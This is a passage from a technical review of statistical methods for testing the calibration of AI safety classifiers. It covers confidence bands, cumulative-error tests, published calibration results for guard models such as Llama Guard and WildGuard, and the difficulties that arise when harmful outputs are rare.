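The paper builds the band by sorting the items by prediction and considering every run of neighbouring items. If the curve never falls, the first item in a run has the lowest true probability and the last has the highest. The number of harmful items in the run therefore gives an upper limit on the true probability at the first item and every lower prediction, and a lower limit at the last item and every higher prediction. The paper calculates these limits from the exact binomial distribution and keeps the tightest ones at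 each point. With $N$ distinct predictions there are $N(N+1)/2$ runs and two limits for each, so allowing each limit an error probability of $\alpha/(N^2+N)$ keeps the total at or below $\alpha$.

This protection makes the band wide. The running example has only four distinct predictions, so a 90% band uses 20 limits, each with an error probability of 0.005. At a prediction of 0.05, the band extends from about 4.9% to 10.0%, while the pointwise interval extends from 5.5% to 8.7%. The band just includes 5%, so the evaluator can't reject calibration, even though the same 50 harmful responses were outside the consistency band. With 10,000 distinct predictions, each limit of a 95% band has an error probability of about five in ten billion. The paper suggests using only runs that start and end at multiples of 0.001, which leaves at most about half a million runs.

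Even so, according to the paper, the bands need at least 5,000 items to be narrow enough to be useful. In its simulations, which used 512 to 32,768 items, the 95% bands had an average coverage above 99.8% whenever the true curve met the assumption, so they are wider than necessary.

If the true curve has a dip, the guarantee no longer holds, but the band can sometimes reveal the dip. In the earlier example of a dip, 30% of the 1,000 responses given a probability of 0.3 were harmful, but only 10% of the 1,000 given 0.6 were. The 95% band's lower limit is therefore about 27% at 0.3, and its upper limit is about 13% at 0.6. Because the band assumes the curve never falls, the 13% upper limit also applies at 0.3. The lower limit there is above the upper limit, so no curve that never falls can satisfy both. Smaller test sets may not reveal even a large dip. In the paper's simulations of a curve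 that fell by 27 percentage points in the middle of its range, the limits crossed in 14% of test sets with 1,024 items, 81% of those with 2,048, and all of those with 4,096.

A simultaneous confidence band also allows the evaluator to turn the test around. The usual null hypothesis is that the classifier is calibrated. In an inverted test, the null hypothesis is that it is miscalibrated by more than some tolerance $\varepsilon$:

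$$|c(x) - x| > \varepsilon \quad \text{for some } x$$

The evaluator rejects this hypothesis if the whole band lies within $\varepsilon$ of the diagonal, and can then say with 95% confidence that the error is no larger than $\varepsilon$ anywhere. A small test set produces a wide band and so makes the test harder to pass, which is appropriate when the test is meant to support a safety claim.

In their main example, Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues fitted three models to US births in 2017 to predict whether a baby would weigh less than 2,500 grams, which happened in 8.1% of cases. They tested the models on a million births they had set aside. The standard Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which compares predicted and observed counts in bins, rejected all three models. The honest band for the first model contained the diagonal everywhere. At a prediction of 5%, the band for the true rate ran from 4.6%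 to 6.7%, so the model understated the risk there by at most 1.7 percentage points. The bands for the other two models were well away from the diagonal and showed which predictions were miscalibrated.

A tolerance of one percentage point may be reasonable when a safety classifier predicts 0.45, but at 0.001 it would allow a true rate eleven times the prediction. An evaluator could instead require the band to lie between half and twice the prediction. The same guarantee covers this test because it applies to the whole curve at once.

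### Tests that need no bins

An evaluator can also avoid estimating the curve at all and add up the errors instead. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, sort the items by prediction and plot the running total

$$C_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(y_i - p_i)$$

against $k/N$, the share of items counted so far. If the classifier is calibrated, this cumulative-difference plot stays close to zero. Where it understates harm, the plot climbs, and where it overstates harm, the plot falls. The slope between two points is the average gap between observed and predicted harm for the items between them. The height of the plot at any one point matters less, since it carries over errors from lower predictions.

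In the earlier example of cancelling errors, ten equal-width bins hid both errors, but the cumulative plot shows them. It rises by 0.0022 over the first 80% of responses, where 30 were harmful instead of the predicted 8. It has no net change across the group predicted at 0.01, then falls by 0.0022 across the group predicted at 0.05.

Chance also makes the plot wander. Tygert (2021), in *Cumulative deviation of a subpopulation from the full population*, who uses similar plots to compare groups of people, suggests drawing a triangle at the origin to show roughly how far. For a formal test, Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues use the plot's range, its highest value minus its lowest, also known as the Kuiper statistic. This equals the largest total error over any interval of predictions. For a calibrated classifier, its average in large samples is about 1.60 times

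$$\sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i)}$$

and the range divided by $\sigma$ has a known distribution that gives a P-value. There are no bins to choose. The paper also proves that the range shrinks towards zero for a calibrated classifier as the test set grows. ECE doesn't if the bins become narrower while the number of items in each stays limited.

However, the range can be a weak test where predicted probabilities are low. In the running example, $\sigma$ is about 0.00088, so a range of 0.0022 is 2.5 times $\sigma$ and has a P-value of roughly 0.05, even though the 30 harmful responses at 0.001 are far outside the consistency band of 4 to 13. The test compares the rise at 0.001 with the chance variation in the whole test set, and three-quarters of that variation comes from the 800 responses with the highest scores. If the evaluator had decided in advance to plot scores up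 to 0.01 separately, the same rise would be 4.9 times that plot's $\sigma$, which would almost never happen by chance.

The range has a direct connection to decisions. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, define the cutoff calibration error as the largest total error over any interval of predictions in the whole population:

$$\Delta = \sup_{I}\,\Big|\,E\big[(Y-\hat p)\,\mathbf{1}\{\hat p \in I\}\big]\Big|$$

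Here $I$ is an interval, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\hat p \in I\}$ is 1 for items whose predictions fall in $I$ and 0 otherwise. Intervals matter because a developer who blocks everything above a cutoff is blocking an interval of predictions. Adjusting the probabilities before applying the cutoff, while keeping them in the same order, can reduce the developer's expected loss by at most $2\Delta$, on a scale where the losses from a false alarm and a miss add up to one.

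The paper also proves a limit on how far the estimate from $n$ independent items can be from the true value. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the difference is no more than

$$\frac{20+\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

In principle, an evaluator could use this to certify that the error is below a chosen tolerance, as in an inverted test. But for 10,000 items and 95% confidence, the formula gives a limit of 0.22, while a classifier that always outputs zero has a cutoff calibration error of only 0.01 when 1% of responses are harmful. Certifying an error below 0.01 with this formula would take more than five million items, even if the estimate were zero. The formula must hold for every distribution, so it is much looser than a calculation for one particular test set would be.

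Rossellini and colleagues show that no comparable guarantee is possible for ECE when a classifier's output is continuous, unless the evaluator makes a further assumption about the curve. The honest band assumes that the curve never falls, which makes a guarantee possible. If the whole band is within $\varepsilon$ of the diagonal, the true average gap can't be larger than $\varepsilon$.

An evaluator who cares about only one cutoff, chosen in advance, can use a much simpler test. In the running example, 800 responses have scores of at least 0.05, and the scores predict that 80 of them are harmful. If the classifier is calibrated, the number of harmful responses will be between about 68 and 92 in roughly 90% of test sets. With 50 harmful responses among those scored 0.05 and the expected 45 among those scored 0.45, the total is 95, which is outside that range.

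Delong and Wüthrich study another test that needs neither bins nor simulation. The evaluator fits a corrected calibration curve to half of the test set. On the other half, the evaluator divides the probability of the labels under the corrected curve by their probability under the classifier's own predictions. If the classifier's probabilities are right for each item, this ratio averages one, so it exceeds 20 at most 5% of the time, at any sample size. In their experiments on insurance data, a version that averages over many random splits detected medium and large errors well in medium and large samples.

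### A separate coin for every response

All of these methods assume that the items are independent. Consistency resampling draws each response's outcome separately, the honest band relies on binomial limits for independent outcomes, and the P-value for the cumulative plot depends on errors that accumulate independently. Dimitriadis and colleagues caution that CORP's bands require the cases to be independent, or at least exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and that this may not be true in practice.

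The outcomes in the running example aren't independent, because the 20 responses to each prompt tend to have similar outcomes. The upper limit of 45 harmful responses at a predicted probability of 0.05 is correct for 700 independent responses. If the 700 responses came from only 35 prompts, a calibrated classifier could exceed that limit much more often, and the evaluator would need a band that allows for the correlation.

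## How well calibrated are current safety classifiers?

On safety benchmarks, most guard models are poorly calibrated, but published results rarely show how much of the measured error could be due to chance. In an early audit, Liu and colleagues tested nine guards on twelve benchmarks. They calculated ECE from each guard's confidence in its verdict, using 15 equal-width bins. The lowest average ECE was 0.144 on prompts (WildGuard) and 0.114 on responses (MD-Judge). The original Llama Guard averaged 0.285 on prompts.

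According to the audit, much of this error comes from overconfidence. On one set of 1,725 prompts, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with confidence above 90%. MD-Judge and two Aegis guards did not show this tendency.

Calibration was worse under jailbreak attacks. On 602 attack prompts, the six guards that can label prompts had ECEs from 0.349 to 0.693. On the responses to those prompts, ECEs were lower, from 0.121 to 0.308 across all nine guards. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because the attack prompts differ more from the guards' training data than the responses do.

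WildGuard had the best F1 on the attack prompts, 92.8%, but its ECE was still 0.349. (F1 combines the share of harmful texts a guard catches with the share of its flags that are correct.) It is tempting to read this as accurate but overconfident, but the arithmetic doesn't allow it. For any mix of harmful and harmless prompts, the share of wrong verdicts is at most

$$\frac{2(1-F_1)}{2-F_1} = \frac{2 \times 0.072}{1.072} \approx 0.134$$

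Confidence can't exceed 1, so overconfidence can't add more to expected calibration error (ECE) than the share of wrong verdicts. If WildGuard's ECE and error rate were measured on the same verdicts, at least 0.215 of its ECE must come from correct verdicts given with too little confidence.

The audit also found that calibration depends on which model wrote the responses. Llama Guard's ECE was 0.105 on responses from Llama 2 and 0.494 on those from Solar. That difference is probably too large to be chance, but many of the smaller differences could be, because each model contributed only 33 to 69 responses. With 33 responses, a perfectly calibrated guard would have an average ECE of about 0.02 if all its confidences fell in the top bin, and roughly 0.15 if they were spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. One Aegis guard had an ECE of 0.121 on the full set but at least 0.174 on each of the ten single-model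 subsets. ECE can be lower on the full set because pooling the subsets cancels both chance gaps and real errors that run in opposite directions.

### Attempts to correct the probabilities

The usual correction is temperature scaling, which divides the guard's raw scores by a constant $T$ before turning them into probabilities. For two labels, this changes a harm probability $p$ to

$$p_T = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{1/T}}$$

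A temperature of $T = 2$ changes a score of 0.99 to 0.91 and a score of 0.01 to 0.09. It doesn't change the order of the scores or any verdict at a cutoff of 0.5. Developers choose the $T$ that makes the labels in a validation set most likely.

Liu and colleagues fitted $T$ on 450 prompts from one benchmark, XSTest, and applied it to the other benchmarks. Average ECE on responses fell by at most 0.033 for eight of the nine guards and rose for the ninth, MD-Judge. Fitting $T$ on data similar to the test set worked better. On the WildGuardMix prompts, the XSTest temperature reduced Llama Guard's ECE from 0.286 to 0.260, while a temperature fitted on 100 examples from WildGuardMix's training data reduced it to 0.199.

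*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) reports much larger gains for six general-purpose language models used as moderators. Fitted temperatures of 2.7 to 9.0 reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. But Hu fitted each temperature on a random half of the items and tested it on the other half, which came from the same seven benchmarks. Liu and colleagues' smaller gains are therefore probably a better guide to how a guard would do on unfamiliar material. A temperature of 9 also raises a harm probability of 0.01 to 0.38. That may suit a test set where half the items are harmful, but not traffic where harm is rare.

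Contextual calibration is meant to remove any built-in preference a guard has for one label, and it needs no labelled data. The evaluator gives the guard an empty input, such as a single space, and divides each label's probability on a real text by its probability on the empty one. Liu and colleagues found that this reduced average ECE on prompts for five of six guards, by 0.002 to 0.029, but raised WildGuard's from 0.144 to 0.241. On responses, it raised average ECE for seven of nine guards.

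The method can make calibration worse, as it does for WildGuard on one of three benchmarks. WildGuard gives an empty prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction multiplies the odds of harm by 199. A harm probability of 0.01 becomes 0.67 once the two labels' values are rescaled to sum to one. On two benchmarks, the correction appears to work because every prompt is harmful, so raising the harm probabilities lowers WildGuard's ECE, to 0.002 or less. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, where 31% of prompts are harmful, its ECE rises from 0.338 to 0.587.

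Training can also change calibration without aiming to. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) paraphrased chat models' responses and trained six guards, without harm labels, to score all versions of a response alike. On BeaverTails, a benchmark of responses with human labels, ECE fell for four guards. It fell most for the smallest Llama Guard 3, from 0.283 to 0.185, a reduction of about 35%, less than the "up to 40%" in the paper's abstract. ECE rose for both Granite Guardian models, which had been the best calibrated before training. Training for consistency may therefore help an overconfident guard, but a guard can give paraphrases similar scores that are all wrong. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, combining the training with temperature scaling reduced ECE from 0.256 to 0.118.

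### Which guards are best calibrated?

Lek and colleagues compared 13 safety classifiers on seven benchmarks. Their own model, LLaDA-Guard, hides parts of a text and measures how well it can reconstruct them when told that the text is safe and when told that it is unsafe. It converts the difference into a harm probability by assuming that the two labels are equally common. LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE), 0.0875, but Llama Guard 3's was only slightly higher, at 0.0951.

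This ranking depends heavily on one benchmark, PHTest, which contains only harmless prompts. Without it, LLaDA-Guard would still rank first, with an average of 0.077, but Llama Guard 3 would fall from second to fifth, and WildGuard would move up to second.

Lek and colleagues also counted confident errors, meaning wrong verdicts given with more than 90% confidence. Qwen3Guard, the best guard at ranking harmful texts above harmless ones, made substantially more of these errors than LLaDA-Guard. The logarithmic score is especially sensitive to such errors. Llama Guard 4 averaged 1.69 on it, worse than the 0.69 a guard would get by always answering 0.5, although its Brier score of 0.127 was unremarkable.

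Hu tested four guards on about 200 items from each of six benchmarks. Average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.076 for Aegis, 0.092 for WildGuard, 0.155 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.178 for ShieldGemma. The two lowest figures understate the error because Aegis and WildGuard trained on data that overlaps with the benchmarks of the same names. The difference between them is also too small to matter, because with 200 items and confidences spread evenly over five bins, even a perfectly calibrated guard would have an average ECE of about 0.05 from sampling error.

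Different studies also get different results for the same guard on the same benchmark:

| Benchmark | Llama Guard 3 (Liu and colleagues) | Llama Guard 3 (Lek and colleagues) | WildGuard (Liu and colleagues) | WildGuard (Lek and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.145 | 0.077 | 0.198 | 0.080 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.139 | 0.071 | 0.338 | 0.206 |
| XSTest | 0.139 | 0.077 | 0.050 | 0.033 |
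| BeaverTails | 0.323 | 0.266 | 0.232 | 0.127 |

Liu and colleagues' figure is higher in all eight comparisons, often by a factor of about two. The test items were largely the same, so sampling explains little of the difference. The studies may have differed in the instructions they gave the guards, how they extracted probabilities, or the bins they used. ShieldGemma's results vary even more. On BeaverTails, its 9-billion-parameter version had an ECE of 0.21 in Lek and colleagues' tests and 0.48 in Pinneri and Louizos's. ShieldGemma checks a text against one policy at a time, so its result may depend on which policies an evaluator includes and how they combine the answers. A confidence interval from resampling items would not reflect these choices.

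### Guards that reason before they answer

Some newer guards write out a chain of reasoning before giving a verdict. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, compared one of these with ResponseGuard, which outputs a harm probability directly. Both can read images as well as text. ResponseGuard had an ECE of 0.043, which scaling by a single temperature reduced to 0.015. Almost all of the reasoning guard's scores (99.8%) were extremely close to 0 or 1, because its written reasoning usually determines the verdict before the guard gives it.

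Na reports no ECE for the reasoning guard, but a guard whose confidence is always 1 has an ECE equal to its error rate. ResponseGuard was wrong on 17.2% of items, and its F1 score on responses was similar to the reasoning guard's. If their error rates are also similar, the reasoning guard's ECE would be about 0.17.

A reliability diagram for such a guard has just two points, and its consistency band has no width at either. If a score of 0 were calibrated, no text with that score would be harmful, so a single harmful text is enough to reject calibration. An evaluator could try to recover intermediate probabilities by running the guard several times and averaging its verdicts. But when Na resampled the reasoning five times, only 2.5% of verdicts on text and 7.8% of verdicts on images changed.

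### Confidence in the verdict is not the probability of harm

Nearly all of these ECEs measure confidence in the verdict, which can hide where a guard's harm probabilities are wrong. ToxicChat contains 2,853 prompts that people typed into a public chatbot demo, and 362 of them are harmful. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard 3 missed half of the harmful prompts and flagged 5% of the harmless ones. This means that about 59% of the prompts it flagged and 7% of those it passed were harmful.

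If the guard had a confidence of 0.95 in every verdict, its ECE would be about 0.06, because about 89% of the verdicts were correct. Its harm probabilities would be 0.05 for passed prompts, close to the 7% that were actually harmful, and 0.95 for flagged prompts, far above the 59% that were actually harmful. A developer deciding what to do with flagged prompts needs to know about the larger error, but ECE averages it with the smaller one. Lek and colleagues' Brier and logarithmic scores do use the harm probability, but they also reflect discrimination, which is how well the guard separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.

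Hu also reports class-conditional ECE, which is calculated separately for harmful and harmless items. Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model, scored 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones because it flagged nearly everything, including 85% of harmless items.

But class-conditional ECE doesn't test calibration, because it separates texts by their label before comparing confidence with accuracy. In the running example, the calibrated classifier's highest score is 0.45, so with a cutoff of 0.5 it calls all 10,000 responses safe. It is wrong about all 100 harmful ones, with an average confidence of 0.78 that they are safe. Its class-conditional ECE is 0.78 on harmful responses and 0.008 on harmless ones, even though its probabilities are exactly right. A badly calibrated classifier can score zero on both. Suppose one scores 80% of harmful texts at 0.8 and the rest at 0.2, and scores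 80% of harmless texts at 0.2 and the rest at 0.8. In each group, its confidence is always 0.8 and 80% of its verdicts are correct. But if 1% of all texts are harmful, only about 4% of the texts it scores at 0.8 are harmful.

ECE is also class-conditional on any benchmark whose examples all have the same label, such as PHTest or the two all-harmful sets in Liu and colleagues' audit. On an all-harmful set, a guard can get a perfect ECE by always answering "unsafe" with full confidence. The audit's two all-harmful sets make up two-sevenths of each guard's average ECE on prompts.

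### How the studies measured uncertainty

Only Hu gives intervals for ECE:

| Study | Share of harmful items | Intervals for ECE | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 13% to 100%, depending on the benchmark | None | None |
| Hu | About 50%, by design | 95%, for the six general-purpose models but not the guards | Individual items, 2,000 times |
| Lek and colleagues | Not stated, except for PHTest (0%) | None | None |
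| Na | Not stated | None | None for ECE |
| Pinneri and Louizos | Not stated | None | None for ECE |

ToxicChat has the lowest share in the table, at 13%, and is the closest of these benchmarks to ordinary use. Its share is still far above the rates of harm that OpenAI has estimated for ChatGPT.

Hu's intervals are for ECE pooled over all seven benchmarks, about 1,400 items. Among the five models in the main ranking, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE at 0.127 (interval 0.105 to 0.153), and Llama-3.1-8B had the highest at 0.368 (0.343 to 0.395). A calibrated model would average about 0.02 with this many items, so all five are clearly miscalibrated. Even if correlation between items doubled the width of the lowest and highest models' intervals, they would not overlap. But the models in the middle are harder to separate, with Qwen2.5-7B at 0.195 and Mistral-7B at 0.197.

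These intervals reflect only the variation from drawing new items from the same seven benchmarks. Results vary much more between benchmarks. For example, OLMo's ECE is 0.039 on Aegis and 0.446 on BeaverTails. If the seven benchmarks were a random sample from a larger population, a standard 95% interval for OLMo's average ECE across benchmarks would run from about 0.05 to 0.29. That is five times as wide as the interval from resampling items, although the two describe slightly different averages. This is only a rough guide, because the seven benchmarks were hand-picked.

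Hu also left out one benchmark at a time to see whether the model rankings changed. The ranking by F1 never changed, but the ranking by ECE changed in five of the seven cases. This check is the closest any of the five studies comes to treating related items as a group, and none of them resampled whole clusters.

An experiment by Lek and colleagues provides direct evidence that guards' errors can cluster by prompt. They paired each of 250 harmless responses with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. The guards were supposed to judge only the response, but Qwen3Guard's average harm probability was 0.39 higher with the unsafe prompt, and WildGuard's was 0.29 higher. If a test set contains 20 harmless responses to one dangerous-sounding prompt, a guard like this could overstate the harm in all 20. Resampling individual items would treat those as 20 independent errors.

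## What happens to the bands when harmful outputs are rare?

About 13% of ToxicChat's prompts are harmful, so a bin of 2,000 typical prompts would hold about 250 harmful ones. If only one item in a thousand is harmful, a bin of that size holds about two. The band is then so wide relative to the prediction that a classifier can understate harm by half and usually stay inside it. This happens even when all items are independent, as these calculations assume, and clusters of related items make it worse.

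### Count harmful items, not items

Suppose a bin has $n$ items, each with a true probability and a prediction of $p$. Dividing the standard deviation of the observed rate by $p$ gives its relative error:

$$\frac{1}{p}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

The approximation holds when $p$ is small. The relative precision then depends almost entirely on $np$, the expected number of harmful items. In the running example, the 1,200 responses at 0.01 should include 12 harmful ones. At 0.001, the same relative precision would take 12,000 responses.

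The example has only 8,000 responses scored 0.001. A real classifier's scores would vary slightly, and an evaluator might split these responses into four bins of 2,000, each with two expected harmful responses. If the classifier is calibrated, such a bin would contain no harmful responses 13.5% of the time, and the 95% consistency band runs from 0 to 5 harmful responses, or from 0% to 0.25%.

Suppose the true rate is 0.002, double the prediction. The expected count is then four, and the count exceeds the upper limit of 5 only about 21% of the time, so the evaluator would miss the error in roughly four test sets out of five. A simultaneous band for ten bins raises the upper limit to 6, which reduces the chance of detecting the error to 11%.

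Because this band includes zero, no result could show that the classifier overstates harm, even if the true rate were zero. A count of zero falls outside a 95% band only when the expected number is above about 3.7. The chance of detecting an error rises with the expected number as follows:

| Harmful items expected | 95% consistency band | Chance of noticing that the true rate is double | Chance of noticing that the true rate is half |
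|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 to 5 | 21% | 0% |
| 4 | 1 to 8 | 41% | 14% |
| 8 | 3 to 14 | 63% | 24% |
| 12 | 6 to 19 | 82% | 45% |
| 20 | 12 to 29 | 96% | 70% |

To detect 80% of the time that the true harm rate is double the predicted rate, a bin needs enough items for about 12 predicted harmful ones. At a predicted rate of 0.001, that is 12,000 items. Detecting that the true rate is half the predicted rate takes about 25 predicted harmful items, or 25,000 items in total, because halving the rate changes the expected count by less than doubling it does. OpenAI estimates that 0.0001 of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, the two requirements rise to 120,000 and 250,000 items.

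If a bin's predicted harm rate of 0.001 is accurate, a judge model that wrongly marks one in a thousand harmless responses as harmful would roughly double the measured rate.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they test models that predict disease. Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, note that researchers often treat the number of patients with the outcome as the effective sample size. Common rules of thumb are to include at least 100 such patients, or 200 for a calibration curve. In the paper's simulations, estimates of calibration were often imprecise even with 200.

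The running example meets the rule of 100 in total, but only eight of its expected harmful responses are in the lowest group, which holds 80% of the responses, and 45 are among the 100 responses scored 0.45. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) suggests simulating many calibration curves at the planned sample size and checking how much they vary, especially near the probabilities where decisions change. It does this for a covid-19 model assumed to be perfectly calibrated. In samples of 100 patients, about 43 of whom deteriorated, the observed rate among patients with predictions below 5% ranged from 0 to about 30%.

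### Combining bins

Merging neighbouring bins raises the expected count in each bin. *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (2026) starts with 101 narrow bins and merges them until each has enough forecasts, but limits each bin's width to 0.1. This limit keeps the few high forecasts from ending up in one very broad bin.

Both parts of this rule need changing when harm is rare. An evaluator could merge bins until each has about 12 expected harmful items, and cap the ratio between the highest and lowest predictions in a bin instead of the difference. A cap of 0.1 on the difference would let predictions of 0.001 and 0.05 share a bin, where errors in opposite directions could cancel. The binomial calculations remain valid as long as the evaluator sets the bins from the predictions without looking at the labels.

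Too few items fall in the bands at the top of the scale. *Using Machine Learning to Calibrate Storm-Scale Probabilistic Guidance of Severe Weather Hazards* (2020) reports that the observed frequencies were too uncertain to assess its tree-based models' highest probabilities. Merging those bands may not help, since a guard may give very few texts a high score.

Another option is to use all the items to fit a line. If $q$ is the true probability of harm for items with prediction $\hat p$, the evaluator fits

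$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = \gamma + S\,\log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}$$

A calibrated classifier has $\gamma = 0$ and a slope $S$ of 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. Squaring the probabilities in the running example gives a slope of about 0.5, because squaring doubles the logarithm of a small probability. In simulations by Snell and colleagues, 100 events were enough for a 95% interval of about 0.8 to 1.2 for the slope when the base rate was 5% and predictions were widely spread. The running example's 100 harmful responses should be plenty to detect the squaring. But a fitted line can fail to show an error in one group, such as the earlier excess of harmful responses at 0.05.

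### The bootstrap with no harmful items

If none of the 2,000 items in a bin is harmful, the ordinary bootstrap can draw only harmless items for that bin. Every simulated rate is then zero, so the confidence band has no width, no matter how many times the evaluator resamples.

A calibrated classifier produces a bin like this, with no harmful items, 13.5% of the time, even though the band, taken literally, implies that the true rate is exactly zero and the prediction of 0.001 is too high. A nominal 95% bootstrap interval for this bin contains the true rate only about 86% of the time, and nearly all the misses come from test sets with no harmful items.

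CORP's confidence bands have the same fault at the low end. Isotonic regression gives a fitted value of zero to every item scored below the lowest-scored harmful one, so CORP never labels these items harmful when it redraws the outcomes. Consistency resampling avoids this because it draws outcomes from the classifier's predictions, which are above zero.

The textbook formula for a confidence interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, also gives zero width here. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advise against it for language model evaluations with fewer than a few hundred items. In their simulations with 100 items, its nominal 95% intervals covered the true rate 92.5% of the time, and bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%. Those simulations drew true rates evenly between 0 and 1, so most were far from zero, and coverage can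 be much worse when events are rare.

A large test set doesn't necessarily fix the formula. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated its coverage for a true rate of 0.005. Coverage rises slowly to 94.5% with 591 items, then drops to 79.2% with 592. The extra item raises the expected number of events to 2.96, just above the upper limit of an interval calculated from one event. From that size on, every interval calculated from one event misses the true rate, as those calculated from no events already did. About 15% of test sets have exactly one event, which accounts for the drop.

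### Exact bounds and the rule of three

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution directly. If $k$ of $n$ items are harmful, the upper limit of a 95% interval is the rate at which $k$ or fewer harmful items would occur 2.5% of the time, and the lower limit is the rate at which $k$ or more would. It is called exact because its coverage is never below 95%, whatever the true rate or sample size.

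With no harmful items, a one-sided 95% upper bound has a simple formula. The chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^n$, and setting this to 0.05 gives

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation is called the rule of three because $-\ln 0.05$ is close to 3. For 2,000 items, the exact formula and the approximation both give 0.15%, so a bin with no observed harmful outputs could still have a true rate 1.5 times the prediction.

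The Jeffreys interval is a Bayesian alternative. It starts from a prior distribution for the harm rate, Beta(0.5, 0.5), which puts equal weight on rates above and below one half and is concentrated near 0 and 1. After $k$ harmful items in $n$, the distribution becomes Beta($k+0.5$, $n-k+0.5$), and the interval runs between its 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. For a bin of 2,000, the 95% intervals are:

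| Harmful items seen | Item bootstrap | Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.18% | 0% to 0.13% |
| 2 | 0% to 0.25% | 0.01% to 0.36% | 0.02% to 0.32% |
| 6 | 0.10% to 0.55% | 0.11% to 0.65% | 0.13% to 0.62% |

The exact limit of 0.18% is higher than the rule of three's 0.15% because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% error at each end.

Exact intervals are often wider than necessary, so Brown and colleagues prefer alternatives such as the Jeffreys interval and the Wilson interval, a corrected version of the textbook formula. Bowyer and colleagues also recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals. That advice suits most evaluations but is less safe when harm is very rare. Brown and colleagues warn that the coverage of the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals drops sharply at some rates close to zero, and they offer modified versions to correct this. For example,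 if the expected number of harmful items in a bin is 0.17, the unmodified 95% Wilson interval contains the true rate only about 84% of the time, because a single harmful item puts the interval's lower limit above the true rate.

The choice between the Jeffreys and exact bounds can decide whether a bin with no harmful items counts against the classifier. Suppose the classifier predicts a harm probability of 0.1% for each of 2,000 items, and none are harmful. The one-sided 95% Jeffreys upper bound is 0.096%, just below the prediction, so an evaluator who used it would reject calibration. With the exact bound, which is 0.15%, the evaluator would not reject it. The exact bound is the better guide here because a calibrated classifier would have no harmful items in such a bin 13.5% of the time.

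Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that no prior is neutral when there are no events. In their example, none of 167 patients has a serious reaction to a new contrast agent for medical imaging. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the 0.15% risk of the older agent. A prior centred on the older agent's risk gives a 95% bound of 0.11%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety practice, similarly warns that regulators ask companies to use the rule of three for side effects that never appeared in trials, which can make those effects seem more common than they are.

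An upper bound can also mislead when used in a further calculation. The paper gives the example of one author's newborn daughter, who was the first to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three for the test's false-positive rate put the chance that she had the disorder at 1.8%, while using the average of the distribution the paper treats as realistic put it at 5.3%. Similarly, if a guard raised no false alarms in testing, using a cautious upper bound on its false-alarm rate would give a low estimate of the chance that a flagged text is harmful.

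An informative prior is awkward for a calibration test, though, because centring it on the classifier's own prediction, the most obvious choice, assumes part of what the evaluator is trying to check.

### Why ECE says little, and what to use instead

In the running example, the classifier that always outputs zero had an ECE of 0.01. If only one item in a thousand is harmful, its ECE falls to about 0.001. With bins of 2,000 items and a harm rate of 0.001, chance alone gives a perfectly calibrated classifier an average ECE of about 0.0005. The always-zero classifier's ECE is only about twice the calibrated one's, and both look excellent.

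This kind of problem is well known in weather forecasting, where most measures of yes-or-no forecasts approach trivial values as the event becomes rarer (Ferro, 2007, *Verification for deterministic forecasts of rare, binary events*). It also affects recent machine-learning work. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.008 on a dataset where 34 of 2,417 items (1.4%) are positive, but always predicting zero would have scored 0.014.

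A more informative measure is the ratio of observed to expected harmful items. In the earlier example of cancelling errors, ECE was zero with ten equal-width bins. The ratios for the four groups, with exact 95% intervals, show both errors:

| Predicted probability | Expected | Observed | Gap in rate (percentage points) | Observed / expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 8 | 30 | 0.28 | 3.8 (2.5 to 5.3) |
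| 0.01 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 1.0 (0.5 to 1.7) |
| 0.05 | 35 | 13 | 3.1 | 0.37 (0.20 to 0.63) |
| 0.45 | 45 | 45 | 0 | 1.0 (0.8 to 1.2) |

The gap at 0.001 is less than a tenth of the gap at 0.05, but it is the larger error as a ratio. Estimating the ratio precisely still takes many harmful items. For a model that predicts blood clots, Snell and colleagues calculated that an interval of about 0.9 to 1.1 would take 302 events, with 22% of patients having a clot. When the outcome is rare, the same width takes about 384 events, because the factor $1-p$ is close to 1 and barely reduces the variance. At a harm rate of 0.1%, that means about 384,000 items.

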